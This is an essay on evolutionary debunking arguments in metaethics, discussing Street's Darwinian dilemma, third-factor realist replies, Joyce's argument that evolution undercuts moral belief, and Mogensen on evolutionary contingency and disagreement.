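*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), by the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and his colleagues, examined ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral assessments of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting prior possession. Of the 962 assessments found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people could admire open theft as a display of dominance.

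Levy and Levy emphasise how much societies differ. Some permit harm only to outsiders, while others permit harm to certain members of their own group, such as women or disabled people. In experiments where people in many societies divided money, the offers they made and accepted varied substantially. This is compatible with Curry's findings, because two societies can both approve of reciprocity but disagree about what a person owes in return and to whom.

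Even perfect agreement among the 60 societies would not show that other species would agree with us. All these people inherited their basic tendencies from the same ancestors, so for this purpose they are a sample of one. They might agree because any intelligent social species would come to value cooperation, or because our particular ancestors did. To distinguish these explanations, we need evidence from species that evolved separately.

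In *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), the philosopher of biology Powell argues that repeated evolution is weaker evidence against contingency when the species inherited the same developmental machinery. It is stronger evidence when distant lineages reach the same result independently, as vertebrates and octopuses did with camera-like eyes. By this standard, the similarities between humans and chimpanzees are weak evidence of convergence, since both may have inherited them from a common ancestor. Parental care is better evidence, because it evolved separately in birds, mammals, some fish and some insects. There are fewer clear cases of reciprocity between unrelated animals, and biologists dispute many of them. The main evidence from outside our species on an impartial sense of fairness comes from models. We know of no moral thinker that evolved independently of us, so we cannot learn from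 these animals what one would judge.

### Culture instead of selection

Levy and Levy doubt that natural selection did much to shape what people consider right or wrong. Attitudes to slavery, women and gay people have changed greatly within a few centuries or even decades, which is too fast for genetic evolution. They also suspect that Street chose examples that suit her argument. Many people think racism deplorable, though it is hard to see how this belief would have helped anyone's genes to spread. Conversely, few people think it permissible to kill their stepchildren, though that belief might have been advantageous. Street can reply that culture and reflection lead our judgements away from our basic tendencies, but those judgements are then weaker evidence of the tendencies.

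Levy and Levy also argue that the biological models explain less than Street needs them to. Most concern pairs of individuals and leave out hierarchy. More importantly, they explain how animals behave, whereas Street wants to explain what people value. Under Hamilton's rule, selection would favour a parent that fed its young whether it did so from love, from habit or because their cries were annoying, but reflection might begin very differently in each case.

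Some of this evidence is less damaging to Street's argument than it looks. The recent changes are mostly in views about who deserves equal treatment, and people still cared about their own survival and their children throughout. Selection may have had a large influence on those two concerns and much less on how far people extended their sympathy.

If many of our norms come from culture, they could be less contingent or more contingent. Levy and Levy suggest that a rule against harming others indiscriminately may be what Daniel Dennett calls a "good trick", an obvious solution that intelligent creatures will keep finding. For example, people in many places cover their heads in strong sun, and we can explain this without a gene for it. Other intelligent species that had to live together might discover the same rule whatever their ancestry. The cake models also support this idea, since the types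 that become more common in them could spread by imitation as easily as by inheritance.

On the other hand, culture can also give people different starting points. If societies with much the same genes disagree about whom one may harm, a person's starting point depends on where and when she was born as well as on her species. The contingency would then be partly historical, and reflection would have to overcome differences among humans before anyone compared us with lions or bees.

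Our evolutionary history may make a large difference even if culture is important. Levy and Levy's evidence also comes from one species. It shows that people with similar evolved tendencies can acquire different norms, but not that creatures with very different tendencies would acquire the same ones. Similarly, human cuisines vary enormously even though we all have much the same digestive system, but no society lives on grass, because humans can't digest it well enough.

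## Street's Darwinian dilemma

In the same 2006 paper, Street uses selection's influence on our values to argue against realism. She thinks realists cannot explain why the judgements selection led us to make should match evaluative truths that hold independently of anyone's attitudes. In her view, any other cause of our values would raise the same difficulty if it had influenced them widely enough and scientists could best explain that influence without mentioning such truths. So if culture did more than selection to shape our values, as Levy and Levy believe, someone could build a similar argument on culture.

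Her argument runs as follows.

1. Natural selection has had a very large influence on our evaluative judgements.
2. If realism is true, this influence either led us towards the independent evaluative truths or did not.
3. If it did not, most of our evaluative judgements are probably false.
4. It could have led us towards those truths only if grasping them helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce.
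5. There is a better scientific explanation of our judgements, in which grasping evaluative truths plays no part.
6. It is not the case that most of our evaluative judgements are probably false.
7. So realism is false.

Both non-naturalist and naturalist realists might hope to escape the dilemma. Non-naturalists think that evaluative truths are not facts about the natural world and cause nothing in it. Naturalists think that each evaluative fact is a natural fact, as water is H₂O. They may therefore reply that selection could easily have equipped us to detect evaluative facts, since it equipped us to detect other natural facts. Street answers that naturalists must first work out which natural facts are the evaluative ones, and that they have to rely on their existing evaluative judgements to do so. For example, they judge that Hitler was depraved and infer that depravity consists in having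 a psychology like his in certain respects. Selection influenced those judgements too, so naturalists face the same dilemma over whether it led us towards the correct identifications.

### If selection did not lead us towards the truth

Street compares this option to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. Since the wind and tides have nothing to do with where the sailor wants to go, she could reach Bermuda only by luck. Similarly, if selection favoured whatever judgements helped our ancestors to reproduce, and this had no relation to what was really valuable, we could have arrived at the truth only by luck. Street thinks that luck on this scale is extremely unlikely, since we could have made countless other evaluative judgements.

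If selection shaped our value judgements without regard to their truth, how likely they are to be correct depends on the odds we assign to the alternatives. Suppose I judge that if someone has helped me, I have a reason to help them in return. It might instead be true that I have a reason to harm them, or that their help gives me no reason either way. If these three possibilities were equally likely, my judgement would have a one-in-three chance of being correct, and ten independent judgements of this kind would have a 1 in 59,049 chance of all being correct. But a realist may reject equal odds because she finds it far more plausible, on reflection, that we should help our helpers than that we should harm them. Street can reply that selection also shaped the realist's sense of what is plausible. In later work, Street compares the realist to someone who insists, with no independent evidence,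 on having won the New York lottery. The comparison is fair only if we have no better reason to believe one set of values than another, and the realist denies this.

An obvious objection is that people have reflected on their values for thousands of years and changed many of them, so they could have corrected for the influence of selection. Street agrees that reflection has greatly altered our judgements, but she denies that it gives us an independent check on them, because we have to rely on some judgements to examine others. For example, we might test the judgement that we should return help against the judgement that it is unfair to take help and give none. But if selection distorted all the judgements we started with, it distorted both of these. Street compares reflection under these conditions to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

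This does not quite rule out reflection correcting itself, because faulty tools can sometimes improve one another. Engineers can make a flat metal plate without a flat one to copy. They rub three uneven plates together in pairs to find the high spots, then scrape these away until every pair fits. Two plates might fit because one bulges where the other is hollow, but three can fit in every pairing only if they are all flat.

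The engineers succeed because no other shape passes their test. Reflection tests whether our judgements fit one another and the known facts, but a set of false judgements might pass that test. An intelligent bee who cared only about her colony could have coherent values, and so could a human who disagreed with her. If realism is true and their values really conflict, at least one of them is mistaken, but neither could discover this by checking their own values for coherence.

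The contaminated-tools argument shows that reflection has no outside check. If most of our starting judgements happened to be true and the false ones conflicted with them, reflection might still remove the errors, but we could not tell from the coherence of the result that we had reached the truth. Street makes clear that the argument also assumes that selection's influence had no relation to evaluative truth. Scientists, too, test their beliefs against other beliefs, but she thinks their starting beliefs need not be mostly mistaken. Our ancestors did better if they could tell where the cliffs and predators were, so selection gave us some reliable beliefs about our surroundings.

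A realist could also accept the sceptical conclusion. Street calls it implausible, but Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, points out that she does not argue against it. Even if the rest of her argument is right, it shows only that either anti-realism is true or we cannot trust our evaluative judgements. Most realists would find scepticism very hard to accept, so they have good reason to look for a relation between selection and the truth.

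### If selection did lead us towards the truth

What Street calls the tracking account is the obvious suggestion that our ancestors did better because they could recognise evaluative truths. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested something like it to her in correspondence. He thought selection might have favoured the ability to respond to reasons in humans, as it favoured speed in cheetahs and long necks in giraffes.

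Street prefers what she calls the adaptive link account, on which evaluative judgements connect an organism's circumstances with responses that help it to survive or reproduce. The reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface does this too, as does the mechanism that closes a Venus flytrap when an insect lands on it, but Street thinks evaluative judgements do it through conscious experience. Someone who experiences another person's help as a reason to help in return will tend to do so, and under the conditions for reciprocal altruism this leaves her with more offspring.

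Both accounts imply that it was advantageous to judge that one should return help, but they differ on why. On the tracking account, the judgement was advantageous because it is true, and our ancestors gained by grasping this. On the adaptive link account, people who made the judgement returned help, so their partners kept helping them, which was an advantage whether or not the judgement was true. Street compares the two accounts as scientific explanations and thinks the adaptive link account is better in three respects.

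The adaptive link account is more parsimonious than the tracking account. To explain why people judge that they should return help, it requires only creatures that meet repeatedly and benefit from one another's help. The tracking account also requires an independent truth about reciprocity. Such a truth may still exist, but we do not need it to explain the judgement.

The adaptive link account is also clearer. We can easily explain why it helps to know that a fire or a predator is nearby, since the fire could burn us and the predator could eat us. But not every truth is worth detecting. Most organisms would gain nothing from detecting electromagnetic waves of the lowest frequencies, and the necessary organs would use up energy. A non-naturalist's truth about reciprocity cannot affect anyone in the way a fire or a predator can, so she has to explain how grasping it helped. She might say that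 people who grasped it returned favours and kept their partners. But they kept their partners by returning favours, and this would have worked equally well if their judgement about reciprocity had been false.

Finally, Street thinks the adaptive link account explains more than the tracking account. It explains why people judge that help calls for help rather than harm, since anyone who harmed her helpers would soon have none. A defender of the tracking account can say only that it is true that help calls for help and false that it calls for harm. The adaptive link account also explains tendencies that many of us reject on reflection, such as the tendency to treat outsiders worse, which the tracking account cannot explain by their truth. The adaptive link account explains why nobody thinks that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it. It also connects seemingly unrelated judgements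 about survival, children and reciprocity by showing that each would have helped our ancestors to reproduce.

Berker accepts that this could be an important part of the explanation, but doubts that it is complete. Suppose I judge that I have some reason to return a favour today, but a far stronger reason to stay with my sick child. The weaker reason may not motivate me at all, in which case it is unclear why selection would have favoured my recognising it. The same is true of the judgement that I may return a favour but don't have to. Berker also asks why we did not evolve just to want to return help, without judging that we should. Street suggests in a note that evaluative judgement is more flexible than a reflex, which may explain why we have more than reflexes, but desires are flexible too. These gaps do not support the tracking account, since adding independent truths would not fill them.

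### Explanations through a third factor

Street claims that a realist who thinks selection led us towards the truth must accept the tracking account. Berker argues that she uses "tracking account" in two senses. In the broad sense, selection brought our judgements into line with the evaluative truth, by whatever route. In the narrow sense, selection did so because true judgements were advantageous. Such a realist has to accept the broad claim, but Street's scientific criticisms apply only to the narrow one.

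A belief can match a fact even though neither caused the other. In Berker's example, a person intends to stay home sick tomorrow and tells a friend, who believes it. The next day, the person does stay home. The friend's belief did not keep the person at home, and staying home did not cause the belief, which the friend had formed the day before. The person's intention explains both.

Many realists offer an explanation of this kind, in which a third factor both causes us to make a judgement and makes the judgement true. The factor causes the judgement through selection, but its link to the judgement's truth is not causal. The realist claims only that the factor makes the thing good, as the pain an act inflicts might make the act wrong. Robert Nozick suggested in 1981 that helping others serves fitness through the same features that make it ethical. For example, returning help sustains a partnership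 that benefits both sides. This benefit would explain why selection favoured the judgement that we should return help, and a realist can add that it also makes returning help good.

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, holds that the strongest version of the challenge is to explain why our normative beliefs correlate with independent normative truths. His explanation, which he calls a pre-established harmony, assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. On that assumption, many of the things selection led us to value really are good, because selection favoured judgements that promoted survival. Erik Wielenberg uses our cognitive faculties as the third factor. A creature needs certain faculties to believe that it has rights, and on his view having those faculties is enough to give it rights. Any creature that believes it has rights is therefore correct.

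In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune appeals to pleasure and pain. Selection made our ancestors enjoy nourishing food, sex, their children's welfare and good standing in their group, because those who enjoyed these things pursued them more vigorously. We came to value these things largely because we enjoy them. Selection did not make pleasure itself good, but if pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, then much of what we value in this way is good.

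Skarsaune considers what follows if pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, and what follows if this is false. If it is true, selection has led us towards some important truths. If it is false, we are wrong to think that a headache is a reason to take an aspirin, or that root-canal surgery is better with an anaesthetic than without. Many of our evaluative judgements would then be false whatever evolution had done, and a realist could admit this without embarrassment.

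This argument covers only part of our values. It explains why we would be right to think we should return favours only if people enjoy returning them. Skarsaune replies that selection seems to have influenced such judgements less strongly, since we can reject them. He cites a passage in Luke's gospel as evidence that Christian ethics rejects reciprocity. But the passage tells people to do good to their enemies as well, which hardly implies that they owe nothing to those who help them. Street also denies that a realist can appeal to pain at all, because she thinks its badness depends on how we respond to it.

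Street has two further answers, which Berker discusses at length. The first is that third-factor explanations assume what is in question. She accepts that any defence of our senses must at some point rely on our senses, but thinks some defences are still informative. Suppose I want to know whether I can reliably detect the objects around me. It would be useless to say that there are six chairs and a table in the room, that I evolved to judge that there are, and that I am therefore reliable. It would be more useful to say that creatures can bump into objects, eat them or be eaten by them, so creatures that detected objects accurately left more descendants. Street thinks third-factor explanations resemble the useless answer, because the realist assumes that survival is good and then observes that selection led us to value it.

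A bee could defend her values in the same way. She could assume that the colony's welfare is good, observe that selection led bees to promote it, and conclude that bees know what is good. A human might think her badly mistaken if she cared nothing for individual bees, but her explanation would be as coherent as his. Biologists might have found that accurate eyesight gave our ancestors no advantage, but it is much harder to see how any species could use a third-factor explanation to find that selection had misled it about its most basic values, since it would be using those same values to check them.

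Street's second answer is that the dilemma also applies to the value judgements behind these explanations. To use Enoch's explanation, we must know that survival is good, and to use Nozick's, we must know that benefiting others makes an act good. Selection influenced these judgements too, so the realist must say whether it led us towards the truth. Another third-factor explanation would raise the same question.

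Realists can answer that this demand may be too strict, since no one could explain why our evaluative judgements are reliable without using any evaluative judgement. Bhogal tries to strengthen the case against realists by clarifying the sense in which the match between moral beliefs and moral truths would be a coincidence. Scientists often reject a theory because it implies that some striking match is a coincidence. Bhogal argues that third-factor explanations do not answer this kind of objection once we understand the moral case properly. Other realists, including Ronald Dworkin, accept that the match is lucky but deny that this is a problem.

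### Reflection as a capacity of its own

Some realists think the evolutionary explanation leaves out too much. Selection may have given us general intelligence, but we use it for many things that never helped our ancestors to reproduce. William FitzPatrick argues that people can train their evolved capacities within a culture and then use them to work out what is right, much as they do in science and mathematics. Parfit also thought that creatures who evolved to respond to reasons could go on to recognise reasons that had given their ancestors no advantage. If they are right, we may believe that we should return help because we have thought about it and seen that we should. Selection would then not fully explain our belief, even though it also pushed our ancestors in this direction.

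Street considers the proposal that our ability to grasp evaluative truths is a by-product of some other capacity, as our ability to do astrophysics is. She asks whether that other capacity had any relation to evaluative truth. If it had none, it would be a remarkable accident for it to produce an ability to grasp such truths. By-products are common in evolution, but she thinks this ability would have to be complex and highly specialised, like a fully developed human eye, which nobody would suppose arose as a by-product of something unrelated. If the other capacity already included some basic grasp of evaluative truth, the realist must explain how that grasp evolved. Street thinks the only explanation left is the tracking account, on which selection favoured it for grasping the truth, and she has already rejected that account.

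The comparison with the eye is not entirely convincing. Astrophysicists understand stars through observation, mathematics and ordinary reasoning, without a special organ for the task, and ethics might likewise need no special faculty. Someone who thinks she should help a friend who has helped her can see by ordinary reasoning that she has no ground for treating a helpful foreigner differently. FitzPatrick and Parfit have this kind of correction in mind.

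Yet she reaches this conclusion from the premise that being helped gives us a reason to help in return. Street can accept that general intelligence lets us extend our values, make them consistent and give some of them up, but she asks why the premises we start from should be true. Astrophysics began with an ability to discover physical features of the world, and we can explain why that ability was useful. The realist needs a comparable explanation for ethics, unless some evaluative premises are self-evident, as Sidgwick believed. The realist may reply that mathematics is in a similar position. The philosopher Hartry Field argued that if numbers exist but cause nothing, realists about mathematics have trouble explaining how mathematicians succeed in forming true beliefs about them. This suggests that the problem is not unique to ethics, though it does not explain how anyone comes to know either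 subject.

### Reasons for belief

Another objection is that Street's argument would undermine reasons for belief as well as reasons for action. Our ancestors presumably did better if they took a rustle in the grass as evidence of a predator. Street can explain why detecting predators helped them. But the presence of a predator is a different fact from the rustle being a *reason to believe* that one is there. An independent truth about what counts as a reason for belief seems no more useful in explaining our ancestors' success than an independent truth about reciprocity. If we therefore stopped trusting our judgements about evidence, Street's argument would undermine itself, because we would lose our grounds for believing in evolution and for preferring the more parsimonious of two explanations.

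Street confines her argument to reasons for action, but she says in a note that she thinks it also applies to realism about reasons for belief. Extending the argument this way need not undermine it. The conclusion would be that reasons for belief depend on our attitudes, and we could still use the standards of evidence we accept. Parsimony would count against the tracking account only for people whose attitudes give parsimony weight, but these include the realists she is arguing with.

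A realist might try to treat the two kinds of reason differently. Our ancestors would have gone hungry or died if their ways of forming beliefs had often led to false expectations, so selection had some tendency to favour ways that led to the truth. This explains why our beliefs about predators are fairly reliable. But to show that we are also right about *reasons* for belief, the realist must assume that we have reason to form beliefs in ways that lead to the truth. That is plausible, but it is a judgement about reasons, and selection may have encouraged us to make it. If she may assume it here, it is hard to see why she may not also assume that survival or pleasure is good when she defends her values.

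Berker thinks a much older problem lies behind the dispute, namely how to justify our most basic faculties without relying on them. He argues that evolutionary theory adds little to this problem and that giving up realism does not solve it.

### How anti-realism removes the coincidence

Street's own solution is that what is valuable depends on our evaluative attitudes, which selection and other causes gave us. This reverses the tracking account, on which selection led our ancestors to recognise evaluative truths that already existed. She says that nothing was valuable before there was life, and that creatures began to value things because those that valued certain things tended to survive, not because they recognised any value.

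Street can accept the adaptive link account, or any better explanation that scientists may find, because she does not need evaluative truths to have influenced our evolution. On her view, things are valuable for us because our attitudes, on reflection, favour them, so it is no coincidence that we evolved to value much that is valuable for us. For example, selection inclined our ancestors to return help, and on the constructivist version of her view, we have a reason to return it if our judgement that we should do so survives reflection.

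Berker argues that Street's objections to third-factor explanations apply equally to her own explanation. Enoch assumes that survival is good, and Street assumes that a person's attitudes determine her reasons. If we can ask Enoch how he knows this, we can ask Street the same question about her assumption. Street answers that an alien with completely different values could reach her view from the same considerations, including the Darwinian dilemma, so the view does not rest on values that selection happened to give us. Berker doubts this because Street's view seems to imply that if the emperor Caligula had perfectly coherent values that favoured torturing people for fun, he would have conclusive reason to do it. An alien who was more certain that Caligula had no such reason than of any other claim about reasons would have good grounds to reject Street's view. Street has defended the implication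 at length elsewhere, which suggests that her argument depends partly on which evaluative judgements people are willing to give up.

Berker also argues that anti-realism removes less of the coincidence than it seems to. If my attitudes determine my reasons, it is no surprise that I am usually right about what I have reason to do. Even this may fall short of knowledge, because a belief can be guaranteed to be true and still be held on foolish grounds, as the belief that beliefs exist can be. My attitudes also do not determine anyone else's reasons. I might often be right about other humans' reasons, since their attitudes may be much like mine, but I could not expect to be right about those of a creature that had evolved separately. If I judge that an intelligent bee has a reason to spare her brothers, then on Street's view the truth of my judgement depends on the bee's attitudes.

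I could improve my judgement by finding out what the bee values and then applying Street's principle that a creature's attitudes determine its reasons. But as Berker points out, a realist who knew that pleasure was good could likewise find out what the bee enjoys and infer what she has reason to do. Both of us can learn about the bee by ordinary observation, but we must first know a general principle about reasons. If nothing in the bee's values tells her to pursue pleasure, however long she reflects, the realist's principle implies that she still has a reason to pursue it, while Street's implies that she has none.

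Street's solution makes value depend on evolutionary history. If selection had given us the attitudes of bees and those attitudes had withstood reflection, we would have reason to do what bees do. An anti-realist who rigidifies value to our actual attitudes would describe the case differently.

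## Joyce's argument that evolution undercuts moral belief

Street gives up realism because she will not accept that most of our evaluative judgements are probably false. The philosopher Richard Joyce starts from much the same biology and reaches a sceptical conclusion about morality. In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), he argues that our moral beliefs come from a process that had nothing to do with whether they are true, so we have no justification for them unless we find support elsewhere. His argument has four steps.

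1. Natural selection gave us a capacity for moral judgement because it helped our ancestors to cooperate.
2. We can explain this capacity, and the judgements people make with it, without assuming that any of those judgements is true.
3. If we can explain a belief completely without assuming that it is true, we are not justified in holding it unless it has independent support.
4. So our moral beliefs are unjustified unless they have independent support.

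### Why selection might favour moral judgement

Street thinks selection gave us tendencies to value particular things, such as our children's survival. Joyce asks why we think in moral terms at all. According to Artiga's *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (2015), Joyce holds that selection acted on a capacity for moral concepts. He thinks humans naturally come to regard some acts as forbidden, but their culture largely determines which ones.

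In *The Myth of Morality* (2001), Joyce had already suggested why this capacity would be useful. *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022), a lecture handout on metaethics, sets out his reasoning. Selection favoured helping relatives, and then helping anyone who would help in return. Joyce thinks it did this by disposing people to believe that they *must* help, whatever else they want. Merely wanting to help would have been less reliable, because a tired, distracted or tempted person often fails to act on such a wish. Nor could our ancestors have calculated that helping would spread their genes, since they knew nothing about genes. In the 2006 book he adds that the thought that one must help ends deliberation and makes people ready to punish others and to feel guilty themselves.

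This partly answers Berker's question of why we did not simply evolve a desire to return help. But temptation can also override a belief about what one must do, and such a belief influences only people who care about doing what they must.

Joyce counts morality as innate if it exists today because certain genes gave our ancestors a reproductive advantage. According to the blog review *Moral Skepticism, Part II* (2008), he endorses the innateness of morality only as a plausible, testable hypothesis, and he admits that moral thinking may be a product of culture, as Levy and Levy suspect. If it is, the first step of his argument fails, but the rest might survive. Sinclair points out in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology* that a sociological explanation could also support the claim that we can explain moral judgements without assuming their truth.

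### Practical clout

Joyce thinks moral judgements purport to have a special authority, which he calls practical clout. A moral requirement is supposed to be inescapable, meaning that it applies to people whether or not they have any motive to comply. It is also supposed to have rational authority, meaning that everyone to whom it applies has a reason to comply. Rules of etiquette are arguably inescapable but lack rational authority. It is rude to talk with your mouth full even if you don't care about manners, but a diner who cares neither about manners nor about what others think of him may have no reason to stop. But if a man poisons his rival for money, we still condemn him after learning that money was all he cared about, and we think he had a reason not to do it.

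Joyce holds that clout is essential to morality, so a community that did not attribute it to its rules would not have moral rules. This leads to his error theory, which is separate from his evolutionary argument. The theory holds that moral judgements are untrue because they attribute clout to certain requirements and nothing has clout. *The error in the error theory* (2008) agrees that nothing has absolute authority but denies that moral judgements presuppose it. It argues that even if people generally assumed that morality had such authority, their assumption would not be part of what moral claims mean.

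The evolutionary argument concerns whether moral beliefs are justified, and an unjustified belief may still be true. Joyce's earlier book illustrates this with John, who is paranoid and believes that Sally is out to get him. He would believe it whatever she did, so his belief is unjustified, but it may be true. To conclude that he is probably wrong, we would need an independent reason to think that Sally means him no harm. Similarly, Joyce cannot infer from the evolution of moral belief alone that there are no moral requirements. According to the lecture handout, he needs a further argument, which, if it worked, would establish that conclusion without any help from evolution.

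### Testing the belief pill

Joyce supports the third step with a thought experiment. In it, you believe that Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. You then discover that someone slipped you a pill that produces this belief, and that another pill would have convinced you that he won. Joyce says that your belief now belongs "on the dubious list". It may still be true, and you could regain your confidence by consulting a history book, but the pill gave you no evidence for it.

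The pill example is convincing partly because the pill affected only one belief, which you can check against your other beliefs about the past. As Street argues, we can't check all our moral beliefs at once in this way. If a pill had given you every belief you have about the physical world, it would be much less obvious what you should conclude.

The pill also produces a particular belief, whereas evolution produced a capacity to form beliefs. Joyce therefore imagines another pill, which makes you form beliefs about Napoleon while random features of your surroundings determine what those beliefs are. You should distrust them too. But the comparison now assumes that whatever prompts our moral judgements is as irrelevant to morality as those random features are to Napoleon. *Evolution, naturalism, and the worthwhile* (2011) objects that the evolved moral sense can serve new purposes in developed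 moralities such as Aristotle's. In Sinclair's example, I judge that Jones is acting wrongly partly because he is torturing someone. Evolution may explain why I can make moral judgements, but the victim's agony helps to explain why I make this one, and hardly anyone thinks the agony is irrelevant to whether Jones is acting wrongly.

Joyce could object that this reply takes a moral truth for granted. Sinclair answers that the pill example also relies on our knowing something, namely that Napoleon was a man who had nothing to do with the pills. If we knew only that a pill had given someone beliefs about X, we could not tell whether those beliefs had any connection with the truth, since X might be the chemical composition of the pill. To show that evolution had no connection with moral truth, Joyce must first say something about what moral truth would be like.

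It is hard to say how much either side may assume. A woman who claims to communicate with ghosts cannot defend her reliability by assuming that there is a ghost in her attic. Yet any defence of our senses must at some point rely on them, and Sinclair thinks we may likewise start from some moral assumptions, provided we are willing to revise them. Joyce can reply, much as Street does, that we need physical objects to explain why our senses evolved but do not need moral truths to explain why moral judgement did.

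The third step is too demanding in any case. I am justified in believing that the sun will rise tomorrow, although tomorrow's sunrise did not cause my belief. A more reasonable requirement would be that something suitably connected with a belief's truth helps to explain the belief. The regularities that make the sun rise meet this requirement, and the agony of Jones's victim may too.

Lillehammer (2003), in *Debunking morality*, replies to earlier arguments of this kind with a more extreme example, in which evil spirits imposed the whole practice of moral judgement on us to bring about our extinction. Lillehammer points out that if we learned this, we would have to rethink many of our moral commitments, but we would still have other justifications for not committing genocide. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a discreditable origin discredits everything we do in the name of morality.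 But Joyce already allows for independent support, and he can ask where these other justifications come from. Moral justifications may also have come from the spirits, and justifications that appeal only to what people want may not apply to someone who wants a genocide.

### The naturalist's reply

A naturalist can challenge the second step by arguing that moral facts do figure in the evolutionary explanation under another description. Suppose we explain Jo's belief that the water in her pipes has frozen by saying that the H₂O in them has frozen. Her belief still responds to the fact it is about. Sterelny and Fraser identify moral facts with facts about cooperation and the practices that support or undermine it. Suppose hunters come to believe that they ought to share meat because groups that share it cooperate better. On this view, their belief responds to a moral fact and helps them because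 it is true. Sterelny and Fraser claim only a partial vindication of morality, since they think selection for true moral beliefs was one influence among many.

Street would ask how naturalists know which natural facts are the moral ones. Joyce objects that no natural fact has clout. The fact that sharing supports cooperation, for example, may give a selfish hunter no reason to share if he would never suffer for keeping the meat. *Question authority* (2010) accepts much of what Joyce says about moral attitudes and practices but defends a naturalism in which moral facts need no clout. If that account of morality is defensible, evolution may have led us to recognize moral facts after all.

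The dispute about clout also explains why Street and Joyce disagree. Both could accept that if moral truth is independent of our attitudes, evolution leaves us without justified moral beliefs. Street denies this independence and so keeps evaluative truths, while Joyce insists that moral truth would have to be independent, because he thinks truths that depended on people's attitudes would not bind someone with different attitudes. Sinclair quotes a later admission by Joyce that the debunking argument "has teeth only if certain metaethical arguments succeed". Part of Joyce's evidence for clout is the way people talk about morality. Sinclair replies that people also talk as if some of their moral beliefs were justified, so if the way they talk settles what morality must be like, it also counts against Joyce's scepticism.

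Street's target is also much broader than Joyce's, since she argues against realism about every kind of value, including prudence. Joyce confines his scepticism to morality, but his argument may apply to other values too. Königs (2022) asks in *Problems for Moral Debunkers* whether it would also undermine our beliefs about our own well-being. Natural selection explains the belief that my survival is good for me at least as easily as it explains the belief that I must keep my promises.

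### Could we have believed otherwise?

Joyce objects that moral truth played no part in causing our moral beliefs. Cobbe worried more that we would have had other beliefs if we had evolved as bees did. In *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, Mogensen (2014) thinks that recent philosophers have concentrated on Joyce's objection and neglected Cobbe's worry. He illustrates the difference with whales. Selection explains why whales have tails that propel them through water, but not why their flukes are horizontal when fish have vertical tail fins, since neither arrangement is better for swimming. Whales have horizontal flukes because they descend from land mammals that ran by bending their spines up and down.

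Either complaint could be right without the other. If every intelligent species came to believe that it should return help, the belief would not be an accident of our ancestry, but its truth might still have played no part in producing it. A belief can also depend on an accident and still be well founded. In Mogensen's example, Albert eats too much spaghetti, cannot sleep, goes for a walk and finds the corner shop open at one in the morning. If he had not loved spaghetti, he would still believe that the shop closed at midnight. That is no reason for him to doubt his new belief, because the accident led him to good evidence.

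The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed a more worrying accident. He had studied at Oxford, and that was why he accepted a distinction between statements true by their meaning and statements true because of how the world is. His counterparts at Harvard rejected it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, argues that Cohen's choice of university does not add to his reasons for doubt. White sees no clear reason why an Oxford philosopher should be more confident if just as many philosophers rejected the distinction but were spread randomly between the two universities. In White's view, Cohen should instead be troubled that other competent philosophers disagree with him.

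One might instead say that contingency matters because it makes a true belief lucky. Justin Clarke-Doane helps to test this idea by asking separately whether we would have kept our moral beliefs had they been false, and whether we could easily have had false ones. Most realists think that moral facts could not differ unless natural facts did too, so for Jones's act not to be wrong, something about it would have to be different. If it caused no agony, for example, I would not condemn it. Merely learning that evolution gave me the capacity to judge does not show that I would have made the same judgement whatever the moral truth.

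Whether we could easily have been mistaken depends on how easily we could have believed something else. If evolution had made our moral beliefs almost inevitable and they were true, we could not easily have gone wrong. As Mogensen points out, even if our ancestry made a great difference to what we believe, we could hardly have belonged to a distantly related species. We could much more easily have grown up in another society, so by this test our upbringing should worry us more than our ancestry.

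Mogensen nevertheless thinks that evolutionary contingency can give us a reason for doubt, and he agrees with White that the reason must come from disagreement. He answers the objection that no intelligent bees exist to disagree with us by imagining eighteen people dividing a restaurant bill. You work out that each person owes $43, but you correctly predict that your seventeen companions, all experts at mental arithmetic, will arrive at $45. Before they do, you use a ray gun to make them agree with you. You should be no more confident in your answer than if they had disagreed aloud, because the reason for their agreement has nothing to do with the bill. Likewise, Mogensen thinks that if only an accident in the history of life kept intelligent bees from existing, their absence should not reassure us.

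White doubts that an imaginary opponent can threaten a belief, since someone could conceivably disagree with anything. Mogensen answers that your companions *would* have disagreed if you had not intervened, which is more than a bare possibility. But you know what they would have said and that they are good at arithmetic. We know much less about what a species that never existed would have thought, especially after reflection.

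If we did know, the origin of the disagreement could also matter. I can discount a father's praise of his daughter's violin playing if I know he is biased. Mogensen (2016) argues in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement* that the explanation for a disagreement affects how seriously we should take it. If Albert's counterpart had stayed in bed, we could say he had not seen the shop. If a human and a bee disagreed only because each had inherited different intuitions, the human could not point to any similar failing in the bee. So contingency adds to Joyce's complaint only if such a disagreement should reduce our confidence.

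### What ideal reflectors might do

Creatures who reflect with full information will know how they acquired their attitudes. If Joyce is right and they find no independent support for morality, they might give up moral concepts. They could still love their children and hate cruelty, and many would behave much as before. But they would no longer think that someone indifferent to cruelty had a reason to avoid it.

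They might instead keep moral concepts because they are useful. Joyce defends a version of this called moral fictionalism, on which people continue to think and talk in moral terms without believing that what they say is true. This fits awkwardly with his account of why morality evolved. If moral thought helps us because we believe we really must keep our promises, someone who regards that requirement as a fiction may find promises easier to break. Perfectly self-controlled reflectors would not need the fiction themselves, but they might, like Railton's A+, want their weaker and less informed selves to go on believing in morality.

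A third possibility is to discard only the attitudes that selection explains. Königs writes that Joshua Greene and Peter Singer use evolution, among other considerations, to undermine the intuitions behind deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even if they have the best consequences. They hope to do this without undermining utilitarianism. Mogensen notes that in 1981 Singer had drawn the weaker conclusion that if a moral principle has a biological basis, its wide acceptance is no evidence that it is an absolute moral truth.

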